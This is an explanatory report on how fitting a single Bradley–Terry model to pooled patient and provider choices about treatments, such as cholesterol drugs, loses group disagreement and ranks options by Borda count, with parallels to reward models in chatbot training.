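# Pooling patient and provider preferences into one model: what is lost

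## What does it mean to pool patient and provider preferences?

A person with high cholesterol may have to choose between a daily tablet and an injection every two weeks. Patients and their providers (physicians, nurses and other professionals who deliver care) often rank options like these differently. A program that recommends treatments can learn from both groups. The simplest way to build one is to pool everyone's choices into one dataset, leave out who made each choice, and fit a single model to all of it. This pooled model produces one consensus ranking for patients and providers alike.

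Statins, which come as tablets, are the standard treatment for high cholesterol. PCSK9 inhibitors are another class of drug, for people who need to lower their LDL cholesterol (the "bad" kind, which builds up in the arteries) further than a statin can. They have been sold as injections for more than a decade, but high prices, insurance restrictions and limited prescribing have held back access, according to ABC News' *FDA approves a first-of-its-kind pill* (2026).

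A physician thinking about a heart attack ten years from now may well favour an injection because it lowers LDL more, while the patient may favour a tablet because needles are unpleasant and a dose every second week is easy to lose track of. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Patient versus physician preferences for lipid‐lowering drug therapy*, found both attitudes in China, and they suspect that many patients do not know how much high LDL raises their risk of heart disease.

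Patients do not always prefer the tablet, though. In *Estimating utility values for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis health states*, a survey about a liver disease, patients favoured daily tablets over monthly or fortnightly injections, but the osteoporosis patients in *Patients’ preferences for osteoporosis drug treatment* preferred an injection every six months to a weekly tablet. The options also change. In July 2026, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), approved the first PCSK9 inhibitor in tablet form, so the stronger drug no longer has to be injected.

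### Turning preferences into numbers

A researcher can ask people to rank a list of drugs, or show them two at a time and ask which they prefer. The two formats are closely related, since a ranking of four drugs contains six pairwise comparisons.

A discrete choice experiment goes further by separating the options into attributes. The researchers invent drugs and describe each by how the patient takes it, how often, what it costs, and how likely it is to damage the liver. Each attribute has a few levels, such as "oral" and "injection". Respondents choose between two of these drugs, then repeat the task with other pairs. Zhang and colleagues left the drugs unnamed so that people would attend to the attributes, and let respondents refuse both drugs. Because the levels vary between questions in a planned way, the analyst can work out how much each one affected people's choices.

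Regulators are taking an interest in such data. EMA's *ICH E22 General considerations for patient preference studies* describes an international guideline on measuring which attributes matter to patients when they make decisions about drugs. The draft went out for consultation in November 2025, and ISPOR's *ICH E22* gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

What the analyst extracts from the choices is a set of utilities. A utility is a number standing for how strongly a person or group favours an option, and the working assumption, which *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* spells out, is that people choose whatever has the highest utility for them. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation* gives the usual form:

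utility of an option = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + (weight 2 × attribute 2) + … + a random part

The analyst estimates the weights. The random part contains everything else, both inconsistent answers and unrecorded influences on the choice. If the dataset does not show whether a respondent was a patient or a provider, the random part also contains the effect of that difference.

To get from utilities to choices, the analyst needs a rule for how often the better-liked option wins. The most common rule for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Write u(A) for the utility of option A, and exp for the exponential function. Then

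P(A chosen over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

Only the difference between the two utilities matters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability, so analysts often fix one option at zero and measure the rest against it. The survey also describes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the favourite from the whole list, then the favourite from what remains, and so on.

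Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients choose between the tablet and the injection, and 80 choose the tablet. If we set the injection's utility at zero, the tablet's utility is the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39, because exp(1.39) is about 4 and 4/(4 + 1) is 80 per cent. If only 30 of 100 providers choose the tablet, its utility for them is the logarithm of 30/70, or about −0.85. The signs differ, so we would recommend the tablet based on a model of the patients but the injection based on a model of the providers.

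The Bradley–Terry model always yields one consistent order, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### Three procedures with one name

People use "pooling" for at least three different operations on data like these, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

One way to pool preferences is to fit a single model to everyone's choices. Of the 200 answers in the example, 110 favour the tablet, so the fitted model gives it a 55 per cent chance of being chosen and a utility of about 0.20. In the rest of this report, "pooled model" means a model fitted this way.

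Another way to pool preferences is to fit a separate model to each group and average the weights. The two utilities, 1.39 and −0.85, average to about 0.27, which corresponds to a 57 per cent chance of choosing the tablet.

The analyst can instead keep both models and average their predictions. The predictions are 80 and 30 per cent, so the average is 55 per cent.

Here the pooled fit and the averaged predictions agree, but only because the groups are the same size. If 300 patients had answered instead of 100, in the same proportions, the results would come apart:

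| Procedure | Chance of the tablet, 100 patients and 100 providers | Chance of the tablet, 300 patients and 100 providers |
|---|---|---|
| One model fitted to all choices | 55% | 67.5% |
| Equal average of the two models' weights | 57% | 57% |
| Equal average of the two models' predictions | 55% | 55% |

In the pooled fit, the number of answers from each group determines that group's weight. With either kind of averaging, someone has to choose the weights. Weighting the groups equally is also a choice, but at least it is visible.

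Only the pooled fit discards group identity, and it does so before fitting starts. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who is choosing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise notes that the formula's standard form treats all evaluators equally. The averaging procedures need group labels to fit the separate models they average. A developer who published only the averaged weights would hide the disagreement from users but could still go back to the two original models.

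The same alternatives arise outside medicine. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco, 2026) studies a retail chain whose customers' tastes differ from store to store. It compares a model fitted to each store's own sales, a single model fitted to the combined sales, and a weighted average of the store's model and one fitted to all the other stores. When each store has few sales, the single model gives the most stable estimates. But when tastes differ, it is biased for every store and may not even recover the centre of the stores' preferences. Similarly, the pooled fit in the toy example gives 0.20, although the midpoint between the patients' and the providers' utilities is 0.27.

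When models are simple weighted sums, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging the utilities they assign, but in large neural networks the two procedures give different results. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained an image generator twice, with different reward settings, and then averaged the two sets of parameter changes equally, with no further training. *BaseReward* (2025) instead averaged the scores from several reward models (models that score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them). No single model averaged more than 81.0 across three benchmarks with images and text, while the plain average of scores reached 82.6. This gain in accuracy is little evidence of whether an average is fair to the groups whose preferences it combines.

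Designers of group recommenders, which suggest a film or a meal for several people at once, face a related choice. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) divides their methods into those that combine the members' profiles before making recommendations and those that combine the recommendations made for each member. A review of health recommenders, *Do recommender systems function in the health domain* (2020), reports an experiment on recipes by Berkovsky and Freyne. Recommendations tailored to individuals were the most accurate, but the system could make them in the fewest cases. Recommending whatever was most popular covered the most cases but was the least accurate, and group-based recommendations came in between.

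*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes two difficulties with modeling people separately. Any one person may supply too little data for a good model, and someone still has to combine the separate models. However, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), sets of only two to four reward models matched the split in people's votes more closely than any single model that always picks one winner could.

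### What a recommender does with the result

To recommend a treatment, the program uses the model's utilities to score each available option, then ranks the options from highest to lowest. If the utilities come from attribute weights, it can also score drugs that no respondent saw. A model fitted before July 2026 could have scored the new PCSK9 tablet on the day of its approval by adding up the weights for "oral", "once a day" and a large reduction in LDL. This is useful, but any error in the weights carries over to every new drug's score.

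Chatbot developers rely on the same step. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback works. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Fang and colleagues show that the usual reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula with a learned scoring function in place of a fixed utility for each option.

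The developers usually assume that all the answers reflect one true scoring function, plus noise. When the answers come from people who want different things, fitting the model implicitly combines their preferences, in a way that *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* calls rather opaque or flawed. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the model "hidden context". One of their main examples is the identity of the person choosing, which is hidden because developers combine the data anonymously. Whether a respondent is a patient or a provider is hidden context in this sense.

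### Three charges against pooled models

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, object to pooling in medicine. They too start from lipid-lowering drugs, and they take neither group to be wrong; patients and providers simply have different priorities. Against pooled models they bring three charges:

1. A pooled model learns what is most often preferred.
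2. It cannot explain disagreement, or identify the types of case in which disagreement is greatest.
3. It cannot adjust its recommendations to whose priorities matter more in a given context.

Templin and colleagues state all this in a couple of sentences to motivate their own model, which has an adjustable balance between the two groups. The sections below test each criticism.

"Most often preferred" could mean the option that most people put first, or the one that wins the most pairwise comparisons. Templin and colleagues also write that standard models reduce differences in preference to an average, which is different from both. Whether a model can explain disagreement presumably depends on what the dataset includes besides the choices.

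The objection about context is the hardest to make precise. A physician's concern about LDL may deserve more weight when the patient has already had a heart attack, and a patient's dislike of needles may deserve more when she has already given up on one injectable drug. If the data include those circumstances, a pooled model might well recommend different drugs to the two patients, even though no one has decided whose priorities should count more in either case.

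## How differently do patients and providers rank treatments?

Pooling patients' and providers' choices would lose little if both groups wanted much the same things from a treatment. Zhang and colleagues asked both groups about the same six attributes of cholesterol drugs, the example Templin and colleagues start from, and the groups' average answers differed noticeably.

### Six features of a cholesterol drug

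The researchers took ten candidate attributes from the literature and cut them to six with the help of a focus group of ten patients and ten physicians. The hypothetical drugs were tablets or injections, taken daily, weekly, fortnightly or monthly. They lowered LDL by 10, 35 or 60 per cent and cost the patient 0, 100 or 200 yuan a month. The risks of liver damage and myopathy (muscle damage) were each 0, 2.5 or 5 per cent.

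Between July and November 2022, 708 patients and 507 cardiovascular physicians each answered nine questions. The analysis used eight of them, and the ninth repeated an earlier question to check consistency. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or answered the repeated question differently, which left 627 patients and 420 physicians.

To compare the groups, the study converted the weights into relative importance. An attribute's relative importance is the difference in utility between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those differences over all six attributes. For patients, going from no risk of liver damage to a 5 per cent risk lowered utility by 1.63 units. The six differences sum to about 6.9, so liver damage accounts for a little under a quarter of the total.

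| Attribute | Relative importance, patients | Relative importance, physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of liver damage | 23.6% | 26.0% |
| Tablet or injection | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| How often the patient takes it | 18.8% | 6.0% |
| Reduction in LDL | 14.4% | 33.5% |
| Monthly cost to the patient | 14.1% | 10.8% |
| Risk of myopathy | 9.9% | 16.1% |

The form of the drug and its timing together account for 38 per cent of total importance for patients and less than 14 per cent for physicians. LDL reduction matters more to physicians than to patients. The differences on liver damage and cost are small enough to be due to chance.

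Patients and providers both preferred tablets to injections on average, and both preferred larger reductions in LDL. They disagreed about how much each of these matters, so they would rank two drugs differently only when one is better in one respect and worse in the other, for example when an injection lowers LDL more than a tablet does.

Zhang and colleagues also expressed the trade-offs in money. Patients would pay about $30 a month for a drug that lowers LDL by 60 per cent instead of 10, and physicians about $92. For a monthly dose instead of a daily one, patients would pay about $40 and physicians $16.50. Physicians put higher prices on everything except convenience, perhaps partly because they would not be the ones paying.

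The percentages in the table depend on which levels the researchers chose. Patients gained 0.82 units of utility when the LDL reduction rose from 10 to 35 per cent, but only another 0.18 when it rose from 35 to 60. Physicians got about two thirds of their gain from the second increase. If the survey had offered only reductions of 35 and 60 per cent, and the weights had stayed the same, LDL reduction would have made up about 3 per cent of the total for patients and 25 per cent for physicians. The 3 per cent is rough, because the patients' two estimates are close together and each has a margin of error. Still, when the choice is between a fairly strong drug and a very strong one, the groups probably differ more than the table shows.

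### Disagreement inside each group

Individual preferences vary widely around the averages. The study's main statistical model estimates a mean weight for each attribute level and a standard deviation, which measures how much that weight varies from person to person. For an injection compared with a tablet, the patients' mean was −1.33, with a standard deviation of 1.76.

Suppose that the weights follow a normal distribution. Zero, the point where a patient does not care either way, then lies 1.33/1.76 = 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, and about 22 per cent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. So about 22 per cent of patients would favour the injection if the two drugs were otherwise identical. For physicians, with a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.73, the figure is about 36 per cent. (Raw weights from two groups are not directly comparable, but the ratio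 of a mean to its standard deviation is.)

The normal distribution is a strong assumption here. The same arithmetic implies that about 30 per cent of patients and 23 per cent of physicians would rather lower LDL by 10 per cent than by 60, with nothing gained in return, which is hard to believe of cardiovascular physicians. A normal distribution always implies that some people have preferences on the other side of zero, whether or not such people exist. The 22 per cent is therefore a rough guide, although it is at least plausible that a patient would prefer injections.

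Zhang and colleagues also ran a latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into classes according to the pattern of their choices. They settled on three classes of patients and three of physicians:

| Class | Share of its group | What mattered most (relative importance) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 | 18% | Tablet or injection (50%) |
| Patients 2 | 65% | Liver damage (25.7%), frequency (24.3%) |
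| Patients 3 | 16% | Liver damage (31.7%), cost (17.3%) |
| Physicians 1 | 12% | Liver damage (34.6%) |
| Physicians 2 | 24% | LDL reduction (43.5%) |
| Physicians 3 | 63% | Liver damage (30.7%), frequency (20.1%) |

About three quarters of the physicians belong to classes that put liver damage first, even though LDL reduction comes first in the physicians' average. The two results come from different statistical models, and the one that divides respondents into classes fitted the choices better for both patients and physicians. Most of the physicians surveyed therefore probably care more about liver damage than about LDL reduction.

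The largest class of patients and the largest class of physicians share their top two attributes, so many patients may be closer to their physicians than the averages imply. They may still want different drugs, because relative importance measures only how strongly an attribute affects a person's choice. Two people can both care a great deal about frequency and want opposite things.

Personal characteristics help only a little in predicting someone's class. Patients' age and self-rated health differed between classes; about half of the third class were in their forties, compared with about a third of the other two. No recorded characteristic of the physicians distinguished the three physician classes. The number of classes was also partly a judgement, since four classes fitted the data even better but were hard to interpret.

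So a model that records only whether each respondent is a patient or a physician would still average over patients who want quite different drugs.

### Who cares more about benefit?

In the cholesterol study, physicians gave more weight than patients did to what the drug achieves. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies and reached the opposite conclusion, that patients value health benefits more than physicians do, while physicians worry more about adverse effects.

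The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. Twenty of the studies used discrete choice experiments or closely related methods and reported how each group ranked the attributes. The two groups gave different ranks to 20 attributes that described a health benefit, such as longer survival, and patients ranked only 11 of them higher. The difference is clearer for adverse effects, where physicians gave the higher rank to 25 of 38, and for the process of treatment (how and how often patients receive it), where patients gave the higher rank to 11 of 16. In half of the 20 studies, both groups ranked a health benefit first.

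Individual studies have found differences in both directions. Fernández, Lázaro-Quintela and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment*, surveyed 105 patients with advanced kidney cancer and 67 oncologists in Spain. Longer survival had a relative importance of 54.7 per cent for the oncologists and 43.6 per cent for the patients. Quality of life mattered about twice as much to the patients as to the oncologists. The published weights also imply that patients cared slightly more about serious side effects (12 per cent against 11) and slightly less about how they received the drug (8 against 11). On all three counts, these results reverse the review's general pattern.

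A more recent American study of follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, is another exception on benefit, which physicians weighted more heavily than patients did. Thomas, Marsh and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences of patients and physicians in the United States*, asked 200 patients and 151 physicians about treatments for cases that had returned or resisted earlier drugs. Both groups cared most about progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows again, but physicians gave it 45.7 per cent of the total weight and patients 35.2. How the treatment is given, including check-ups, accounted for 28.8 per cent among patients and 9.5 among physicians. On average, patients would give up 22.5 months of progression-free survival to have daily tablets with a check-up every six weeks instead of a weekly infusion.

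Results can differ even within one type of cancer. Zhang, He and colleagues describe two studies of melanoma. In one, patients and physicians had the same preferences. In the other, patients cared most about survival, while physicians cared most about adverse effects.

Which group cares more about efficacy depends on the condition, and within a condition it can depend on the study. Patients are more consistently the group that cares more about the process of treatment, though the Spanish kidney study is an exception. *Do patients and health care providers have discordant preferences* (Harrison and colleagues, 2017) reviewed choice experiments that surveyed both groups on any health topic, not just cancer. It found that patients tended to rank process higher, while providers gave higher ranks to outcomes and to "structure", such as staffing and how a service is organised. However, its definition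 of process includes some risks of treatment, which the cancer review counts separately as adverse effects.

Comparing which group cares more can also mislead, because some patients may need less benefit than physicians to accept a treatment while others need more. One study in the cancer review asked 40 physicians and 153 breast cancer patients how large an improvement in survival would justify five years on an aromatase inhibitor, a drug that lowers oestrogen. Among the physicians, 95 per cent gave an answer between 1 and 10 per cent. The patients' answers varied far more, with 30 per cent willing to accept an improvement of less than 1 per cent and 17 per cent wanting more than 20 per cent.

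The difference between patients and providers also depends on the size of the benefit. In another breast cancer study, 42 per cent of patients but only 18 per cent of physicians thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life. For six extra months, more physicians than patients thought it worthwhile (86 per cent against 79 per cent).

### How often do the two groups agree?

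Harrison and colleagues identified 38 papers, published between 1995 and July 2015 and covering 26 diseases or other indications. They counted 4 findings of agreement between patients and providers, 12 of disagreement and 28 mixed results, where the two groups agreed on some attributes but not others.

These numbers add up to 44, which is more than the number of papers. The team's earlier conference poster, *Is there concordance between patient and physicians for aspects of treatment* (2016), breaks the same totals down by the method each paper used to compare the groups, so some papers evidently used more than one method and were counted more than once. The most common method, used in 19 of the 44 comparisons, was to compare the size of the groups' coefficients without a formal test.

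A single attribute can be enough to make a result "mixed", so the figure of four out of 44 can make conflict look more widespread than it is. The cholesterol study's result would also count as mixed, because patients and physicians differed on four attributes but showed no detectable difference on two.

One of the closest matches comes from Germany. Mühlbacher, Stoll and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, gave 131 physicians the same eight pairs of HIV treatments that 218 patients had seen in an earlier study. Relative importance, worked out from the coefficients they report, is very similar in the two groups:

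| Attribute | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Other people cannot tell that the patient has the disease | 41% | 39% |
| Less diarrhoea and nausea | 22% | 19% |
| Able to take part in social life | 16% | 19% |
| Larger gain in life expectancy | 10% | 8% |
| At most three tablets a day | 6% | 6% |
| Long-term side effects unlikely | 6% | 8% |

No attribute differs by more than four percentage points, whereas in the cholesterol study the gap on LDL was 19 points.

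But the researchers in the German study asked physicians "What would your patient choose?", so the results show how well physicians can predict patients' preferences. A physician might correctly predict that a patient will put privacy first and still think that life expectancy should come first. Adding such predictions to a pooled dataset would give the model more information about patients, of varying quality, but none about what providers want. The close match is good news for anyone relying on experienced HIV physicians to speak for their patients, but it does not show that the two groups have the same priorities.

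Other researchers have asked providers different questions. Harrison's team report in the conference abstract *Is there evidence for concordance between patient and physicians* (2016) that 90 per cent of the studies they reviewed asked patients to choose for themselves, while 26 per cent asked providers to choose for themselves. Another 24 per cent asked providers to choose for their patients, 21 per cent to choose for a standardised patient, and 11 per cent to predict what their patients would choose. Thomas and colleagues asked patients whether they would take the treatment they had picked and physicians whether they would recommend it. A physician who would take a risky drug might hesitate to prescribe it, so some of the measured disagreement between patients and providers may come from the wording.

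### How far to trust the surveys

A choice experiment can reveal disagreement only about the attributes it includes. In the German HIV study, both groups also rated 26 features of treatment, one at a time, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0 to 100. Physicians put the importance to patients of a drug that does not cause resistance at 60, while patients put it at 90. For keeping other treatments available, the ratings were 62 and 88. Physicians also underestimated how much patients value a drug that they can take when they have other illnesses, and a dose that can change with their health. None of these four features was among the six in the choice experiment, and the two groups might have looked much less alike if it had used a different six.

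Researchers do not always ask both patients and providers which attributes a survey should include. Harrison's team found that 14 of the 38 papers drew their attributes from both groups, and only five involved every surveyed group in both generating and piloting them. The cholesterol study did include both patients and physicians in its focus group and pilot survey.

The sample in Zhang and colleagues' study is less reassuring. They recruited online through patient organisations and physicians' associations. Only 17 of the 708 patients were over 60, and more than nine in ten physicians were 40 or younger. They report that patients aged 50 and above put the six attributes in the same order as the whole sample. That helps, but it is little evidence about people in their seventies, who may already take several other drugs and may feel differently about one more tablet.

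Drug companies funded or helped to run several of these studies. Ipsen funded the lymphoma study. Janssen-Cilag funded the German HIV study, and the researchers used its marketing database to find physicians known to treat many HIV patients. The sponsor of the Spanish kidney cancer study identified the oncologists the researchers invited. In the cancer review, about a third of the 37 studies recruited physicians, patients or both through market research companies. Physicians known to a company, or willing to join a survey panel, may not be typical of their profession, although none of this shows that the answers are wrong.

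The choices in these experiments are also hypothetical, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently in real life. They also checked how carefully respondents answered. When one treatment was more effective and less risky than the other, and both were given the same way, 10 per cent of patients and 13 per cent of physicians still chose the worse one. When a question was repeated, about a fifth of each group changed their answer. Some of the apparent disagreement between individuals is therefore probably inattention or indecision.

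Random error of that kind would mostly make the comparison between patients and physicians less precise, but uneven recruitment could bias it. In the lymphoma study, physicians referred the patients, and 95 per cent of those invited completed the survey. The physicians surveyed came from databases and panels, and only 8 per cent of the 2,000 invited took part. The gap between the two groups' answers may partly reflect who chose to reply.

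## What does a model trained on pooled choices learn?

Templin and colleagues' first criticism is that a pooled model learns what is most often preferred. This is exactly true when there are only two options, because the fitted model reproduces the share of choices each option received.

### A tablet against an injection

The weights from the cholesterol study let us try this on two realistic drugs. One is a daily tablet that lowers LDL by 35 per cent. The other is an injection every two weeks that lowers it by 60 per cent. Suppose the risks and the cost are equal. Zhang and colleagues measured each weight against a daily tablet that lowers LDL by 10 per cent, so a drug's utility here is the sum of the weights for whatever sets it apart from that baseline:

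| | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet: 35% reduction in LDL | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| **Tablet, total** | **0.82** | **0.39** |
| Injection: 60% reduction in LDL | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| Injection: needle instead of tablet | −1.33 | −0.26 |
| Injection: every two weeks instead of daily | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| **Injection, total** | **0.43** | **1.07** |
| Chance of choosing the injection | 40% | 66% |

The last row comes from the Bradley–Terry formula.

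Pooling the groups in the study's proportions, 627 patients to 420 physicians, gives the injection 51 per cent of the choices and a lead of about 0.03 units of utility in the pooled model. This near tie describes neither group, since patients lean towards the tablet and physicians lean towards the injection. The figure would have been the same if everyone had been almost indifferent. A recommender that ranks by utility would still list the injection first for every patient, because it ignores the size of the lead.

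A slightly larger share of patients would reverse the order. Patients made up 60 per cent of the analysed sample, but nobody had chosen that figure as the weight they should have. Once their share passes about 63 per cent, the tablet comes first. With the same 420 physicians, that would take about 90 more patients, even if nobody changed their mind about either drug.

This illustration uses each group's mean weights, which treats all patients as alike and all physicians as alike, and it leaves out the option of refusing both drugs. The study's standard deviations allow a rough correction for the variation within groups. If individual weights are normally distributed and independent, about 45 per cent of patients and 61 per cent of physicians would choose the injection. The pooled share would then be 52 per cent, and the tablet would win only if patients made up more than about 71 per cent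 of the sample. The exact tipping point is therefore uncertain, but in both versions the recommendation depends on the proportion of patients in the survey.

### With three or more options, the model counts votes

The charge needs correcting when there are more than two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranks options by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. It ranges from 0, when nobody prefers the option to any other, to 1, when everyone prefers it to all the others.

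The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of options drawn uniformly at random, and a separate utility for each option that can take any value.

The proof uses the fact that fitting adjusts the utilities until no small change would make the observed choices more likely. Raising the utility of option A a little makes the model predict more wins for A against every rival. This improves the fit if A won more often in the data than the model had predicted, and worsens it if A won less often. At the best fit, therefore, A's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, must equal its actual wins, and the same must hold for every other option. In a Bradley–Terry model, an option with a higher utility also has a higher predicted average win rate, because it does better against any given opponent. So the order of the utilities is the order of the actual average win rates, which are the Borda counts.

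The result predates its use in AI. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of predicted and actual wins back to Zermelo's original paper on the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo and his early successors assumed that choices followed that model. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to people whose differences are not among the model's inputs.

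### How a majority's first choice can lose

Suppose that 55 patients all rank three drugs in the order A, B, C, while 45 providers all rank them B, C, A. Drug A might be a tablet, B a strong injection, and C a weaker injection on the same schedule. A beats each of its rivals by 55 to 45, so it is both the majority's first choice and the winner of every head-to-head contest it enters. But the Borda counts are:

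- A: the average of 55 and 55 per cent, or 0.55
- B: the average of 45 and 100 per cent, or 0.725
- C: the average of 45 and 0 per cent, or 0.225

The pooled model therefore ranks B first. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these choices shows what happens to the individual pairs:

| Pair | Share who chose the first drug | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
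| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets each drug's average right, but every prediction is off by 18 percentage points. It predicts that A will lose to B, although A was chosen more often when the two were compared in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that when no set of utilities can reproduce all the observed shares, fitting finds the closest match possible with a Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

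*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven of the individual pairwise comparisons and blue wins six, so a Borda ranking puts red first although most of the group ranked blue first.

So "most often preferred" is accurate if it means winning the largest share of comparisons, but not if it means the option that most people would choose. The Borda winner is not obviously the worse recommendation, since everyone in the example puts B first or second, while 45 people put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, but also give the standard complaint that it can reward bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject. A hospital that could stock only one of the three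 drugs might reasonably choose B. Recommending B to a particular patient is harder to justify when both drugs are available and the patient's whole group prefers A.

A small change in how the developer prepares the data can reverse the result. Some chatbot developers reduce the answers for each pair to the majority choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

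### The list of drugs matters, and so does the mix of people

If we take C off the list, A beats B by 55 to 45, and the pooled model recommends A. Including C puts B ahead of A, even though nobody in the example would choose C when B is available. This happens because everyone prefers B to C, but not everyone prefers A to C.

The share of patients needed for their favourite, A, to come first also depends on which options are listed. With only A and B, patients must make up more than half of the sample. With C added, they must make up more than two thirds. If the list held three weaker injections that everyone ranked below B and that providers still preferred to tablet A, patients would have to make up more than 80 per cent. Adding a second-rate tablet to A and B alone lowers the share needed. If everyone prefers A to the new tablet, patients prefer both tablets to B, and providers prefer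 B to both, patients need to make up only a little over a third of the sample.

Similar problems arise when a list includes several versions of nearly the same thing, which voting theorists call clones. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley–Terry learning is sensitive to clones. They are mainly concerned with chatbots, which can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, but a list of drugs could also contain clones, such as the same injection in several doses or from several manufacturers. One proposed remedy gives less weight to options that are close to many others, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

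How often each option appears in the survey also matters. In the version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues prove, an option's score is its average win rate, with each opponent weighted by how often the data collectors drew it. If A and B appear equally often in the example, A wins only when C accounts for less than a tenth of the draws. Two research teams could therefore, in principle, survey the same people about the same three drugs and get different recommendations because their questionnaires paired the drugs differently.

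### Models built from attributes

The theorem assumes that each option's utility can vary independently, but a discrete choice experiment calculates utilities from attribute weights that many drugs share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that such a model cannot always reproduce the Borda ranking. It can also rank two options in the opposite order from the majority, even when every pair appears equally often in the data.

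Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that such a model can rank X below Y even when every respondent prefers X. This can happen because each weight affects many comparisons. Changing the weight for "injection" to fit one pair of drugs better also changes the predictions for every other pair in which one drug is an injection and the other a tablet. If a pair contributes little to the overall fit, the model may rank that pair in the wrong order.

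These constructed cases give little evidence of how often the problem would arise with real drugs. The problem may also be fixable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with showing that a suitable reweighting of the comparisons can make the model agree with both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. The Borda count is therefore a good but imperfect guide to what pooling does in a recommender built on attribute weights.

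### Strong preferences count for little

A comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. One patient may find injections slightly annoying and another may faint at the sight of a needle. If both rank the injection last, the Borda count treats them the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to give less of this information. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

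Suppose 80 per cent of students lose one unit of utility when they see the information, and 20 per cent gain ten. The average student gains 1.2 units, but students prefer not to see the information in 80 per cent of the comparisons.

It might seem that this happens only when the majority is on the wrong side. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Proposition 3.3 shows otherwise, with three options whose utilities vary from person to person:

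| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The published scores differ slightly because they also include each option's tie with itself, but the order is the same. Option a has the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each of the others. The pooled model still ranks b first, because b's 90 per cent win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. In medicine, a could be a treatment that most patients value very highly and the rest don't value at all, and b one that nearly everybody finds acceptable.

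Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory on simulated data. Their options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. For options of 0.8 or more, half of the people got twice the number and the other half got nothing, so the average utility still equalled the number. The Borda count works out to 0.5 for option 0.9 and 0.8 for option 0.7. The pooled model learned utilities that followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average utility.

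A better algorithm would not solve this in general. Suppose half the people value a new drug at +3 relative to the old one and the other half value it at −1. The average is +1, so the new drug is better overall. If the values were instead +1 and −3, the average would be −1 and the new drug would be worse. But if people always choose the drug they like better, the choices split 50 to 50 in both cases, so no method that uses only the choices can tell the two cases apart.

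Real answers are less consistent than that, and the inconsistency gives some information about how strong a preference is. In the cholesterol calculation, a small difference in utility produced a 60 to 40 split, and a larger difference would have made the split more lopsided. But choices barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person who favours the tablet by 5 units chooses it 99.3 per cent of the time, and doubling the gap to 10 units raises that by less than one percentage point.

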